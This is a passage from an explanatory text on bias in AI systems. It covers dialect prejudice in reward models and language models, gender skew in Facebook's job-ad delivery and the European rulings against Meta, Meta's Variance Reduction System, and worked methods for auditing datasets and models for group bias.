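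All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten texts, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model ranked a refusal above an answer that gave out a PIN when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but did the reverse when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?". The researchers found little African American English in the data used to train reward models, which may partly explain the drop.

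The reward models also gave lower scores to answers in African American English than to the same answers in mainstream English. This finding is less certain, because software rewrote the answers into the dialect and awkward rewriting may partly explain the lower scores. Students who speak the dialect had rated the naturalness of such software's output at only 3 out of 5. When the researchers used 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American English and two had no clear preference. But those texts were mostly tweets without a question, which reward models don't usually score.

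All 17 models preferred an answer in mainstream English, even when the question was in African American English. A chatbot trained with them would learn to switch to mainstream English. This is not always a harm, since some speakers of the dialect prefer such answers, but the drop in accuracy is a clearer harm.

Reward models can also favour some groups' opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven older reward models with the survey answers of 60 American groups. The rankings of groups by how well they matched were mostly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. People from the South and people with less formal education matched best. On PRISM, a dataset of people's opinions and ratings, the choice of reward model affected the match more than the group did. The match with all participants combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models, where 1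 is perfect. Choosing another reward model can therefore change the overall match considerably, but the same groups may still match worst.

Image generators can have the same problem. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that optimising pictures for reward models' scores sexualised women, strengthened gender and racial stereotypes, and reduced the variety of people shown.

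Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on web text, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) attributes some of the reward model's biases to that earlier training rather than to raters. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) argues that choosing the reward model with the best benchmark score does not guarantee less bias.

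### Covert prejudice after human feedback

Human feedback can also leave a prejudice in place if raters never see examples that reveal it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 language models tweets in African American English and standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, and never mentioned race. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

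The models associated writers of African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures are evidence of prejudice but do not predict real verdicts or sentencing. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or mistakes could not explain the results.

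Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, trained with it. They scored how favourable each model's associations were on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named African Americans, the score rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt contained only African American English, it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The contrast is large, although the two models also differ in other ways. The test used only nine prompts, so it could have missed a small improvement. They suggest that feedback datasets contain examples that teach models to avoid open racism but none that teach them to treat African American English and Standard American English equally.

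### Newer models still show it

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts in both African American English and standard English. The gap in the next table is the percentage of "yes" answers for African American English minus the percentage for standard English, averaged over the models.

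| Question | Gap (percentage points) | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 | 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 | 19 |
| Hireable? | −31 | 19 |
| Intelligent? | −18 | 16 |
| Angry? | +15 | 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 | 18 |

A model might call the dialect unprofessional because many employers do, so the answers about intelligence are stronger evidence of prejudice. Törnberg wrote only a few texts, by applying a list of grammatical features, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in ordinary writing.

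In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the names in short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Developers may have corrected the bias that auditors usually look for, so a test based on names could miss the prejudice against the dialect.

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models instead of crowdworkers to label text. Models with this prejudice would pass it into new training data through their labels, and switching to another company's model would probably not help.

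The prejudice can be stronger when a model compares two texts directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between DeepSeek-V3's ratings of the two dialects was on average 52% larger when it saw both tweets together. Naming the dialects in these comparisons often widened the gap further, whereas telling human raters the dialect had made them more lenient. Training a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score reduced the gap for some traits but widened it for others.

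*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested step-by-step reasoning as a remedy in a smaller experiment. Three models read 15 pairs of sentences, each with one version in African American English and one in standard English, and had to choose whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the African American English sentences and 8 of the standard English ones, while the other two models showed little or no difference on this question. Telling the models to check their reasoning for bias reduced Haiku's overall bias, and having a second model criticise each draft helped all three. The pairs were not perfectly matched, since one pair had "as hell" in only one version and another had "ain't" in both.

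### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can correct some label bias during training. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxic posts while discouraging it from using signs of African American English. The classifier wrongly flagged far fewer posts in the dialect and lost little accuracy. For chatbots, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, trained reward models under fairness rules, such as scoring an answer the same way when only a person's group changes. This reduced bias in several language models without making their answers worse. Both methods require developers to know in advance which groups to protect.

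Another option is to keep every rater's answer. In the example of the five raters, the dataset would record three votes for "offensive" and two for "harmless", and a model could learn to predict that split. If the dataset also records who gave each answer, a developer can check whether the disagreement is related to dialect or politics. Sap and colleagues recommend this in their study of attitudes. A website still has to decide whether to delete the post, but its moderators would know that raters disagreed about the label.

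*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to chatbots. It links each rating to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it, drawn from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Participants first described their background, their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then wrote their own questions and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. The model with the highest-rated answer continued the conversation.

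PRISM also includes samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, chosen to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity (*PRISM-X*, 2026). These quotas prevent a platform's most active workers from determining the preferences recorded for a whole country. But a sample of 300 that matches the census includes few people from small groups, and the quotas did not cover dialect or political beliefs. To learn what speakers of African American English prefer, developers would have to recruit more of them.

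## Facebook job advertisements and learning from past behaviour

Unlike crowdworkers, Facebook's users mostly don't know that they are labelling data when they click on some ads and scroll past others. Meta, which owns Facebook, records these responses and uses them to predict who will respond to the next ad. Each time the platform shows someone an ad, it gains a training example, labelled by whether the person clicked.

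Meta doesn't have to scrape data on users' past behaviour or pay anyone to produce it, but the data contains no responses to ads that Facebook didn't show. If Facebook rarely shows women ads for mechanics, it learns little about how women would respond to them. The women can't apply for a vacancy they never saw, and will probably never find out that they missed it.

### How an ad reaches a user

Advertisers choose whom they would like to reach, but the platform decides which of those people actually see the ad. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, call this second stage "ad delivery". On Facebook it works roughly like this:

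1. The advertiser supplies a text and a picture, defines an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina, and sets a budget and a goal, such as getting the most clicks.
2. Whenever someone in that audience is about to see an ad, the platform holds an auction among all the ads aimed at that person. It usually places the bids itself, within each advertiser's budget.
3. For each ad, software predicts how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, based on how people responded to earlier ads.
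4. The platform multiplies the bid by this probability and adds a score for the ad's quality. The ad with the highest total wins.
5. The platform records how the person responds and can learn from it.

The formula in the fourth step comes from *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, a 2025 paper on Meta's testing tools, describes a similar auction. An ad with a lower bid can win if the software predicts that it will get more clicks. Advertisers never see the individual bids or predictions.

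### How a small difference in clicks can grow

Each auction has one winner, so an ad can lose most of its views among a group if the software predicts a slightly lower click rate for that group. Suppose a garage pays €1 per click for an ad seeking a mechanic, and the software predicts that 2.2% of men and 1.8% of women will click. Leaving out the quality score, the ad is worth 2.2 cents when shown to a man and 1.8 cents when shown to a woman. If the best rival ad is always worth 2 cents, the garage wins every auction to reach a man and loses every auction to reach a woman.

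In practice, the values of rival ads vary. If they are spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5 cents, the garage wins 70% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women. With equal numbers of men and women online, 70% of the ad's viewers are men, although men would have made only 55% of the clicks if everyone had seen the ad.

Because men now see the ad more often, they make about 74% of the recorded clicks. Software that only counted clicks would greatly overestimate men's interest in the job. Software that divides clicks by views would still calculate click rates of 2.2% for men and 1.8% for women, so the gap would not keep growing. But it would collect less than half as much data on women as on men, so if its initial prediction for women was too low, the error would take longer to detect.

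Besides past clicks, competition between advertisers may also skew an ad's audience. If other advertisers bid more to reach women, an ad with a small budget will lose more of the auctions for women, even if the software predicts that women and men are equally interested. Ali and colleagues tested this by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest.

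### Lumberjacks, cashiers and taxi drivers

To find out whether an ad's content also matters, Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job with the same audience, budget and running time, so all the ads faced the same competition. Each job's ad had five versions, which pictured a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman, a white man or nobody.

Facebook reports the gender of an ad's viewers but not their race. The researchers worked around this with North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They uploaded the names of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so they could infer a viewer's race from the viewer's location.

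In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for ads for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi driver ads. The figures for race are less certain than those for gender because the white and Black voters lived in different areas, so some of the racial gap could reflect local differences in interest in a type of work. The researchers ruled out this explanation for their housing ads by swapping the areas and running each ad again, but did not do so for the job ads.

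Other experiments suggest that the software predicts who will be interested in an ad before anyone has responded to it. The researchers ran ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics, and the audiences were skewed by gender from the start. When they swapped the ads' pictures after six and a half hours, the gender balance reversed within an hour, although men and women clicked at much the same rates as before.

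The researchers also made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. Among all US users, ads with stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 58% male, compared with about 44% for ads with stereotypically feminine pictures. The invisible pictures produced the same skew as the visible ones. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and using the result to choose the audience.

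### The British test

In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness advertised real vacancies on Facebook in the United Kingdom without selecting an audience by gender. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the one for pilots. Women made up 95% of the people who saw the ad for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw the one for psychologists.

Global Witness had also looked up an ad for jobs at Facebook itself. Only 3% of its viewers were 55 or older, compared with nearly 20% of Facebook's British users. That figure is weaker evidence about the delivery software, since Facebook may have aimed the ad at younger people.

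Facebook could still argue that the striking results for mechanics and nursery nurses reflect differences in qualifications. Most trained mechanics are men, so software that selected people only for their skills would also show the ad mainly to men. This defence matters because US law allows employers to aim ads at qualified people, but not at one gender.

### Jobs that need the same skills

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested that defence by advertising pairs of jobs that need the same skills but are in companies or trades with different shares of women. For example, anyone qualified to deliver pizza for Domino's can also deliver groceries for Instacart. If the software delivers ads based only on skills, both ads should reach the same proportion of women.

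| Job | More women | Fewer women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) | Domino's (2% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | Nvidia (19% of all staff) |
| Sales associate | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) |

The figures for sales jobs cover the whole trade, and the figure for Domino's comes from a British pay report, although the ads ran in North Carolina. These figures are good enough to show which employer probably has more women.

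The researchers ran both ads in each pair at the same time and to the same audience, and repeated this with three audiences on Facebook and three on LinkedIn. In all nine Facebook trials, the ad for the employer with more women reached a significantly larger share of women, a result that differences in skills can't explain.

The advertiser's goal explains only part of the gaps. The researchers first asked Facebook to show the ads to people likely to apply. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine trials.

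On LinkedIn, only one of the nine trials found a significant gap, and it was barely significant. This is weak evidence of skew, because nine trials at the usual 5% threshold have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive. For the sales jobs, the statistic for the gap, which must exceed 1.96 to be significant, was at most 2.15 on LinkedIn and at least 11 on Facebook.

LinkedIn could still have a smaller skew. It doesn't report viewers' gender, so Imana and colleagues inferred it from the county, and LinkedIn hides counties with very few viewers. In the trials with published counts, this left about 300 to 500 views of known gender per ad, too few to reliably detect gaps below six to eight percentage points. Women made up 54% of the known views of the Instacart ad and 49% for Domino's, a difference in the expected direction. But the jewellery ad had a smaller share of women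 than the car ad, and the two engineering ads were almost equal, so there is no consistent pattern.

### What outsiders cannot establish

These tests show that Facebook's delivery software skews the audience for job ads, but not why. Aleksandra Korolova, who worked on both American studies, told The Intercept that users' past behaviour was a possible cause. This would fit the results well. If more men than women had clicked on similar ads for Domino's, the software would predict more clicks from men and show the next ad to more of them.

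Other causes would produce the same totals. The software might use gender directly, or infer it from a user's interests. Its image classifier might have learned stereotypes from a different dataset, such as the scraped pictures from which other models learned to link jobs with gender. Women might also prefer working for Instacart. If so, the software's predictions are correct, but it still hides the Domino's vacancy from women who would have wanted it.

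To distinguish between these causes, researchers would need the training examples and the predicted probability for each user. They would also need data on the auctions each ad lost, because a woman may have missed an ad either because her predicted probability was low or because another advertiser bid more. Advertisers receive only totals for the people who saw their ad. A Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept, in response to questions about the 2021 study, that the system uses "many signals" to find ads that people will be interested in, but did not name them. The spokesperson added that Facebook understood the concerns, had taken steps against discrimination in ads and had teams working on the problem.

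Outsiders also don't know how common the problem is. Ali and colleagues' study cost over $8,500 and the 2021 study close to $5,000, and each covers only the researchers' own ads. An employer's lumberjack ad might reach a different audience from theirs.

### The Dutch and French rulings

Under European equality law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, regardless of intent. Complainants do not need to know what happens inside the software. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, used this rule to bring a complaint against Meta in the Netherlands.

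Global Witness had run more job ads in several countries in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of those who saw the ads for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw the ads for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute reasoned that showing job ads is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must not discriminate in providing it. The Institute also found that the test results were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute but did not.

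The institute also held that Meta, which has the data, has a duty to check its software for stereotyping and counteract any it finds. According to MediaLaws, Meta had acknowledged that gender can be one of the software's inputs but did not refute the argument that using it could promote stereotypes.

Meta told CNN in 2023 that it did not let advertisers aim job ads at one gender. Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that this restriction applies in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories. The restriction stops employers from excluding women from an ad's audience, but it doesn't change how the platform chooses who in that audience sees the ad. Ali and colleagues had warned that such restrictions could make the platform's choice more important, because a broader audience gives the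 software more people to choose from.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Global Witness had brought the case with two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the watchdog's finding that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". The watchdog found that this was indirect discrimination.

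The French decision, which is not binding, recommended that Meta take steps to make its job ads non-discriminatory. Meta publicly rejected the ruling in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

The watchdog had given Meta three months, until early 2026, to fix the problem. In October 2026, Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* reviewed both cases and mentioned the deadline, but reported no change to the software in either country. Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann told Anadolu that the Dutch institute had found no discrimination by age, although the tests had also shown differences between age groups. Meta had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

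### The Variance Reduction System

Meta has changed how it delivers ads in the United States. In 2022 it settled a case with the Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The settlement covers only housing, but Meta voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit.

VRS compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it. Meta counts the ads of all kinds that the ad's target audience saw over the previous 30 days and works out each group's share. If women saw 50% of those ads, they should account for 50% of the new ad's views. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences between the groups' actual and expected shares. If women account for 60% of the views and men for 40%, the variance is (10 + 10) / 2, or 10 percentage points. This is the share of views that would have to move from women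 to men.

While the ad runs, the system repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. Users report their own gender, and Meta estimates race from surname and postcode. The part that adjusts the bids receives only the group totals and a numerical summary of each user, without that user's gender or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that the system, if it works, has the same effect as using those traits directly.

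The settlement requires a variance of no more than 10 points for gender in 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and for race in 81% of them. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper on the system's design, reports significant improvements in Meta's own tests.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of identical ads, one with a housing label, which switches VRS on, and one without. The ads were for things like golf and hair products, because Facebook can reject real housing ads that lack the label. They used half of the pairs to measure race and half to measure gender.

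The variance for race was above 10 points in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with VRS it was below 10 in all of them and below 5 in 15. There was less room to reduce the variance for gender, which was already below 5 points in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS.

The researchers could not see Meta's target shares, so they used the average audience of the ads that ran with VRS as a substitute. Those ads were bound to look fairly close to their own average. The results show that VRS gave very different ads similar audiences, but they do not show that these were the audiences the settlement requires.

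On average, ads that used VRS reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six pairs for the hair-product ad, the audience became more balanced, but both groups saw the ad less. When Imana and colleagues split the ad's budget instead of letting VRS adjust the bids, the ad reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less.

The voluntary version for job ads seems much weaker. In three trials per label, the hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without VRS, 55–60% Black with a job or credit label, and 43–44% Black with the housing label. This small test measured only race, so it doesn't show whether VRS reduces the gender skew that the earlier studies found in job ads.

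The settlement's targets also leave loopholes. They count views, not people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. They also give small and large ads equal weight, so if 19% of ads may miss the target for race, Meta could exempt the largest ones. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. Imana and colleagues did not find that Meta does this, but the official reviewer could easily miss it. Meta pays the reviewer, the company Guidehouse, which checks the calculations using totals Meta supplies and has no access to the internal data.

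### Amazon's résumé screener

VRS adjusts the bids but not the predictions. Amazon went further and abandoned its biased recruiting tool, the press reported in 2018. *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie*, a Dutch law article, attributes the tool's preference for men to the characteristics of earlier employees.

Amazon's training data recorded what its recruiters and managers decided, whereas Facebook's records how its users respond. Both contain little about people who were never given the job or shown the advertisement. An employer can see how well its hires did their jobs, but not how well rejected applicants would have done. A screener that learns to copy past hiring decisions will repeat the mistaken rejections along with the sound ones. Language models that score résumés can be biased even if they were not trained on an employer's records, because they have already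 learned from general text.

Skewed ad delivery can also affect a screener's training data. If a platform shows an employer's vacancies mostly to men, mostly men will apply and get hired. A screener trained on that employer's records could learn to prefer men, even if the employer's recruiters had treated every applicant fairly.

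## How to test a dataset and a model for bias

An employer who suspects that its hiring records favour men can check them before using them to train a model that screens applicants. The employer reads the documentation, chooses groups and a reference population, draws a sample, identifies each person's group, and measures each group's share of the sample and the associations in the data. These steps are much the same for CVs, posts and pictures. The trained model then needs separate tests.

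This section uses an invented example throughout. A developer draws 1,000 captioned pictures at random from a much larger scraped dataset. Each picture shows one person, and 400 show a woman. 100 of the pictures have the word "manager" in their captions, and 20 of those show a woman.

### Reading the datasheet

Electronic components come with a datasheet that describes how they behave and what they are for. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset should have one too, and wrote a list of questions for its makers. Several of them help directly with a bias test:

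- Is the dataset a sample of something larger, and how did its makers check that it represents the whole?
- Which groups does it identify, for example by age or gender, and how large is each?
- Did people report their own details, or did someone infer them?
- Who collected the data, and how much did they earn for it?
- Did the makers keep the raw data? Without it, nobody can measure what a filter removed.

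Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read a datasheet's questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans. They also warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. It can still help an auditor decide what to check. A datasheet for ImageNet would have shown that its categories came from a dictionary, giving an auditor good reason to read the list of categories.

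Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets and found that very few contained more than half of the recommended information. While 95% of the pages described how people had already used the data, only 39% described how the makers had sampled, cleaned or labelled it, and 2% named uses to avoid. Among the datasets about people, 15% explained whether users could identify individuals or subpopulations.

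The makers may have published more in their papers, which Rondina and colleagues did not count. Most of the pages had not changed since 2020, so practice may have improved since then. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that the papers on datasheets and on model cards, a similar format for models, each have over 2,000 citations, but citing a format is easier than filling it in.

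### Choosing groups and a reference population

The developer chooses the groups that the system might fail or stereotype, then decides what to compare each group's share of the data with. If women make up 40% of the people pictured in a dataset, the dataset under-represents them relative to an equal split, but over-represents them relative to a user base that is 35% women.

A single score is convenient when there are more than two groups. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, devised one for surveys and suggest also using it on training data. If *p* is a group's share of the data and *q* is its share of the reference population, the index is 1 − ½ Σ|*p* − *q*|, where Σ sums over all groups. For the 1,000 pictures and an equal split, it is 1 − ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 0.9. The amount subtracted, 0.1, is the share of pictures that would have to change group to make the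 split equal. Meta calculates its "variance" the same way.

Hadfield and Konya call any score above 0.8 "excellent", which is generous, since a collection with only 31% women would qualify. The index also depends heavily on how finely the developer divides people into groups. Global Dialogues, an international survey about AI, scores 0.99 for gender alone but averages 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. With 2,699 such combinations, even a perfectly planned sample of 1,000 people could reach only about 0.79, so the raw score makes the survey look worse than it is.

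The index treats overrepresentation and underrepresentation as equally bad, but underrepresentation is usually the more serious problem. An analyst can correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but this makes the results depend on fewer people, and it can't correct for a group that is missing altogether. Dividing the sample size by Σ(*q*² / *p*) gives the effective sample size after weighting. Suppose a group makes up 11% of the population but 1% of a sample of 1,000. The index is 0.9, and the effective sample size is about 500. If the group makes up 1% of the population and 11% of the sample, the index is still 0.9, but the effective sample size is about 900.

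*Less can be more* (2024) uses the effective number of groups, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each group's share of the data. For the 1,000 pictures, this is 1.96, close to the maximum of 2. The formula doesn't take a reference population as an input, but it implicitly uses equal groups as the reference because it reaches its maximum only when all groups are the same size.

### Drawing the sample

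The sample has to be random. The first 1,000 results on a search page are not, because they are selected by rank. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen pictures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). That is 3 percentage points for the 400 women among 1,000 pictures, and about 8 points for the 20 women among 100 managers. Women therefore probably make up between 12% and 28% of the managers in the full dataset, well below their 40% share of the 1,000 pictures.

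If only 10 captions contained "manager" and two of those pictures showed women, the share would still be 20%, but the margin would be 25 points. The range would include 40% and also impossible negative values, a sign that the formula doesn't work for samples this small. Halving a margin takes four times as many pictures, so it makes sense to draw extra pictures for rare captions.

The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent. If 30 of the managers are the same football coach, those pictures contain less information than pictures of 30 different people would. Labeled Faces in the Wild has this problem because it includes many pictures of George W. Bush. If a developer tests 200 captions at the usual 5% threshold, about ten will probably look skewed by chance, even if none is. Testing the skewed-looking captions again on a fresh sample will eliminate most of these false positives.

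### Labelling people and correcting the classifier

The best labels come from the people in the pictures, but scraped data rarely includes such labels. Crowdworkers or software can record perceived gender instead. Software is cheap enough to label millions of pictures, but its mistakes don't average out.

Suppose 30% of the people in a collection are women, and a gender classifier is right 90% of the time for both men and women. It correctly labels 27% of the collection as women. It also mislabels 10% of the men as women, which adds another 7% and brings the measured share of women to 34%. The errors move the result towards an even split because there are more men to mislabel than women.

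A developer who knows the error rates can reverse this. If the classifier correctly labels a share *s* of women and a share *c* of men, and labels a share *m* of all people as women, the true share of women is (*m* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1). Here that is (0.34 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.8 = 30%.

The correction depends on accurate error rates, and those change from one set of pictures to another. The gender classifier that Girrbach and colleagues built was right 97%, 95% and 90% of the time on three test sets. If the 20% share of women among the managers came from such a classifier, and it were equally accurate for both genders, the corrected share would be about 18%, 17% or 12.5%, depending on which accuracy applied.

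Correcting for a classifier's errors can also make the estimate worse. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate suits with men, so it recognises every male manager but only 60% of female managers. If it labels 20% of the managers as women, the true share is a third. A developer who assumes 90% accuracy for everyone would "correct" the 20% to 12.5%, which is further from the true share. Developers can avoid this by labelling some pictures by hand within the category of interest and calculating the error rates there.

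A weak classifier also makes the correction less reliable. At 60% accuracy, the formula divides by 0.2, which makes every margin of error five times as wide. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. If the corrected share is negative, either the assumed error rates must be wrong for these pictures or the sample must be too small. A second classifier is a useful check, given how far two of them disagreed about LAION-5B, but both can make the same mistake.

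### Measuring associations

If captions were unrelated to gender, women would appear in 40 of the 100 manager pictures, which is the expected count. The observed count is 20. Researchers express this difference in several ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 100 × share of all pictures | 40 | 60 |
| Relative change | Observed / expected − 1 | −50% | +33% |
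| Pointwise mutual information | log(observed / expected) | −0.69 | +0.29 |
| Normalised version | The same, divided by −log(share of all pictures with both) | −0.18 | +0.11 |
| Ducher's Z | (Observed − expected) / largest possible difference in that direction | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Relative change is the easiest to read, but it isn't symmetrical, since halving is −50% and doubling is +100%. Pointwise mutual information takes the logarithm, so halving gives log 0.5, or −0.69, and doubling gives +0.69. *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model* (2022) uses the normalised version, which stays between −1 and 1 but also depends on how common the caption is. If the collection had 500 managers, 100 of them women, women would still appear half as often as expected, but the score would be −0.30.

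Ducher's Z, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used on LAION-5B, measures skew as a fraction of the maximum possible. There are 20 fewer women among the managers than expected, and the largest possible shortfall is 40, so Z for women is −0.5. Men exceed their expected count by 20 out of a possible 40, so their Z is +0.5. Z avoids the ceiling on lift that hid weaker gender stereotypes in *StereoTales*. For example, if half of all characters are women, an occupation with 80% women has a Z of 0.6.

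Z is unstable when a group is very small, so Dominguez-Catena and colleagues left out groups below 1% of the data. For the rest, they used bootstrapping, drawing 1,000 new samples from their own sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculating Z for each. The link between men and angry expressions had a Z of 0.42, and 95% of the recalculated values lay between 0.40 and 0.43. For the managers, the range would be roughly −0.7 to −0.3.

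One number for a whole dataset can hide an association like this. *Less can be more* uses Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. For a table of gender (woman or man) against job (manager or not), it is only 0.14, because most of the pictures aren't of managers.

Classifier error also usually weakens a measured association. If software with 90% accuracy had labelled these pictures, correcting for its errors would give shares of 37.5% women overall and 12.5% among managers, a relative change of −67% instead of −50%.

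All these measures compare the managers with the rest of the collection. Against other references, the same 20 women lead to different verdicts:

| Reference | Expected women | Relative change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection itself (40%) | 40 | −50% | Under-represented |
| Equal split | 50 | −60% | Under-represented |
| A workforce with 22% women among managers | 22 | −9% | Within the margin of error |
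| A workforce with 10% women among managers | 10 | +100% | Over-represented |

Reading the captions can also show where a skew comes from. Suppose 60 of the 100 captions are about football managers, all of them men. Women then make up 20 of the other 40, more than their share of the collection. A model that learned only from the word "manager" would still pick up the skew, but adding pictures of women in offices would be a poor way to fix it, because the skew comes from the football captions.

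### Counting a model's errors by group

Now suppose the developer trains a model to recognise managers in pictures and tests it on 400 new ones, with 100 managers and 100 other people of each gender. These are the invented results:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Managers it missed | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Others it called managers | 5 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| All mistakes | 45 of 200 | 45 of 200 |

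The total error rate is 22.5% for both genders, yet the model misses female managers twice as often as male ones and mistakes five times as many men as women for managers. A developer should therefore count each type of mistake separately, as NIST does for face matching. The test set also needs enough people from every group, which is why Gender Shades built its own.

Error rates by group can't reveal bias in the answers that the tester treats as correct. A hate-speech classifier that copies crowdworkers' harsh labels for African American English will look accurate on that dialect. For an image generator, the prompt "a manager" has no correct answer, so the tester can only generate many pictures, count the women, and compare their share with the 20% in the data or with another reference, preferably for several wordings of the prompt.

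### Changing only the name

A paired test gives a model two versions of the same case that differ only in a name or a stated group. Suppose a developer gives a screening model 500 CVs for a manager's job, each once under the name Emma and once under Thomas. The model recommends both versions of 200 CVs and neither version of 220. It recommends only the Thomas version of 50 CVs and only the Emma version of 30.

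Thomas gets an interview 50% of the time and Emma 46%. Only the 80 CVs whose answer changed with the name help show whether this gap is due to chance. Of these, 50 favoured Thomas and 30 favoured Emma. If the name made no difference, each would be equally likely to favour either name, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. If the developer had used a separate set of 500 CVs for each name, the margin of error on the same gap would have been about 6 points, too wide to tell whether the gap was due to chance. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question, so the developer should run each version several times.

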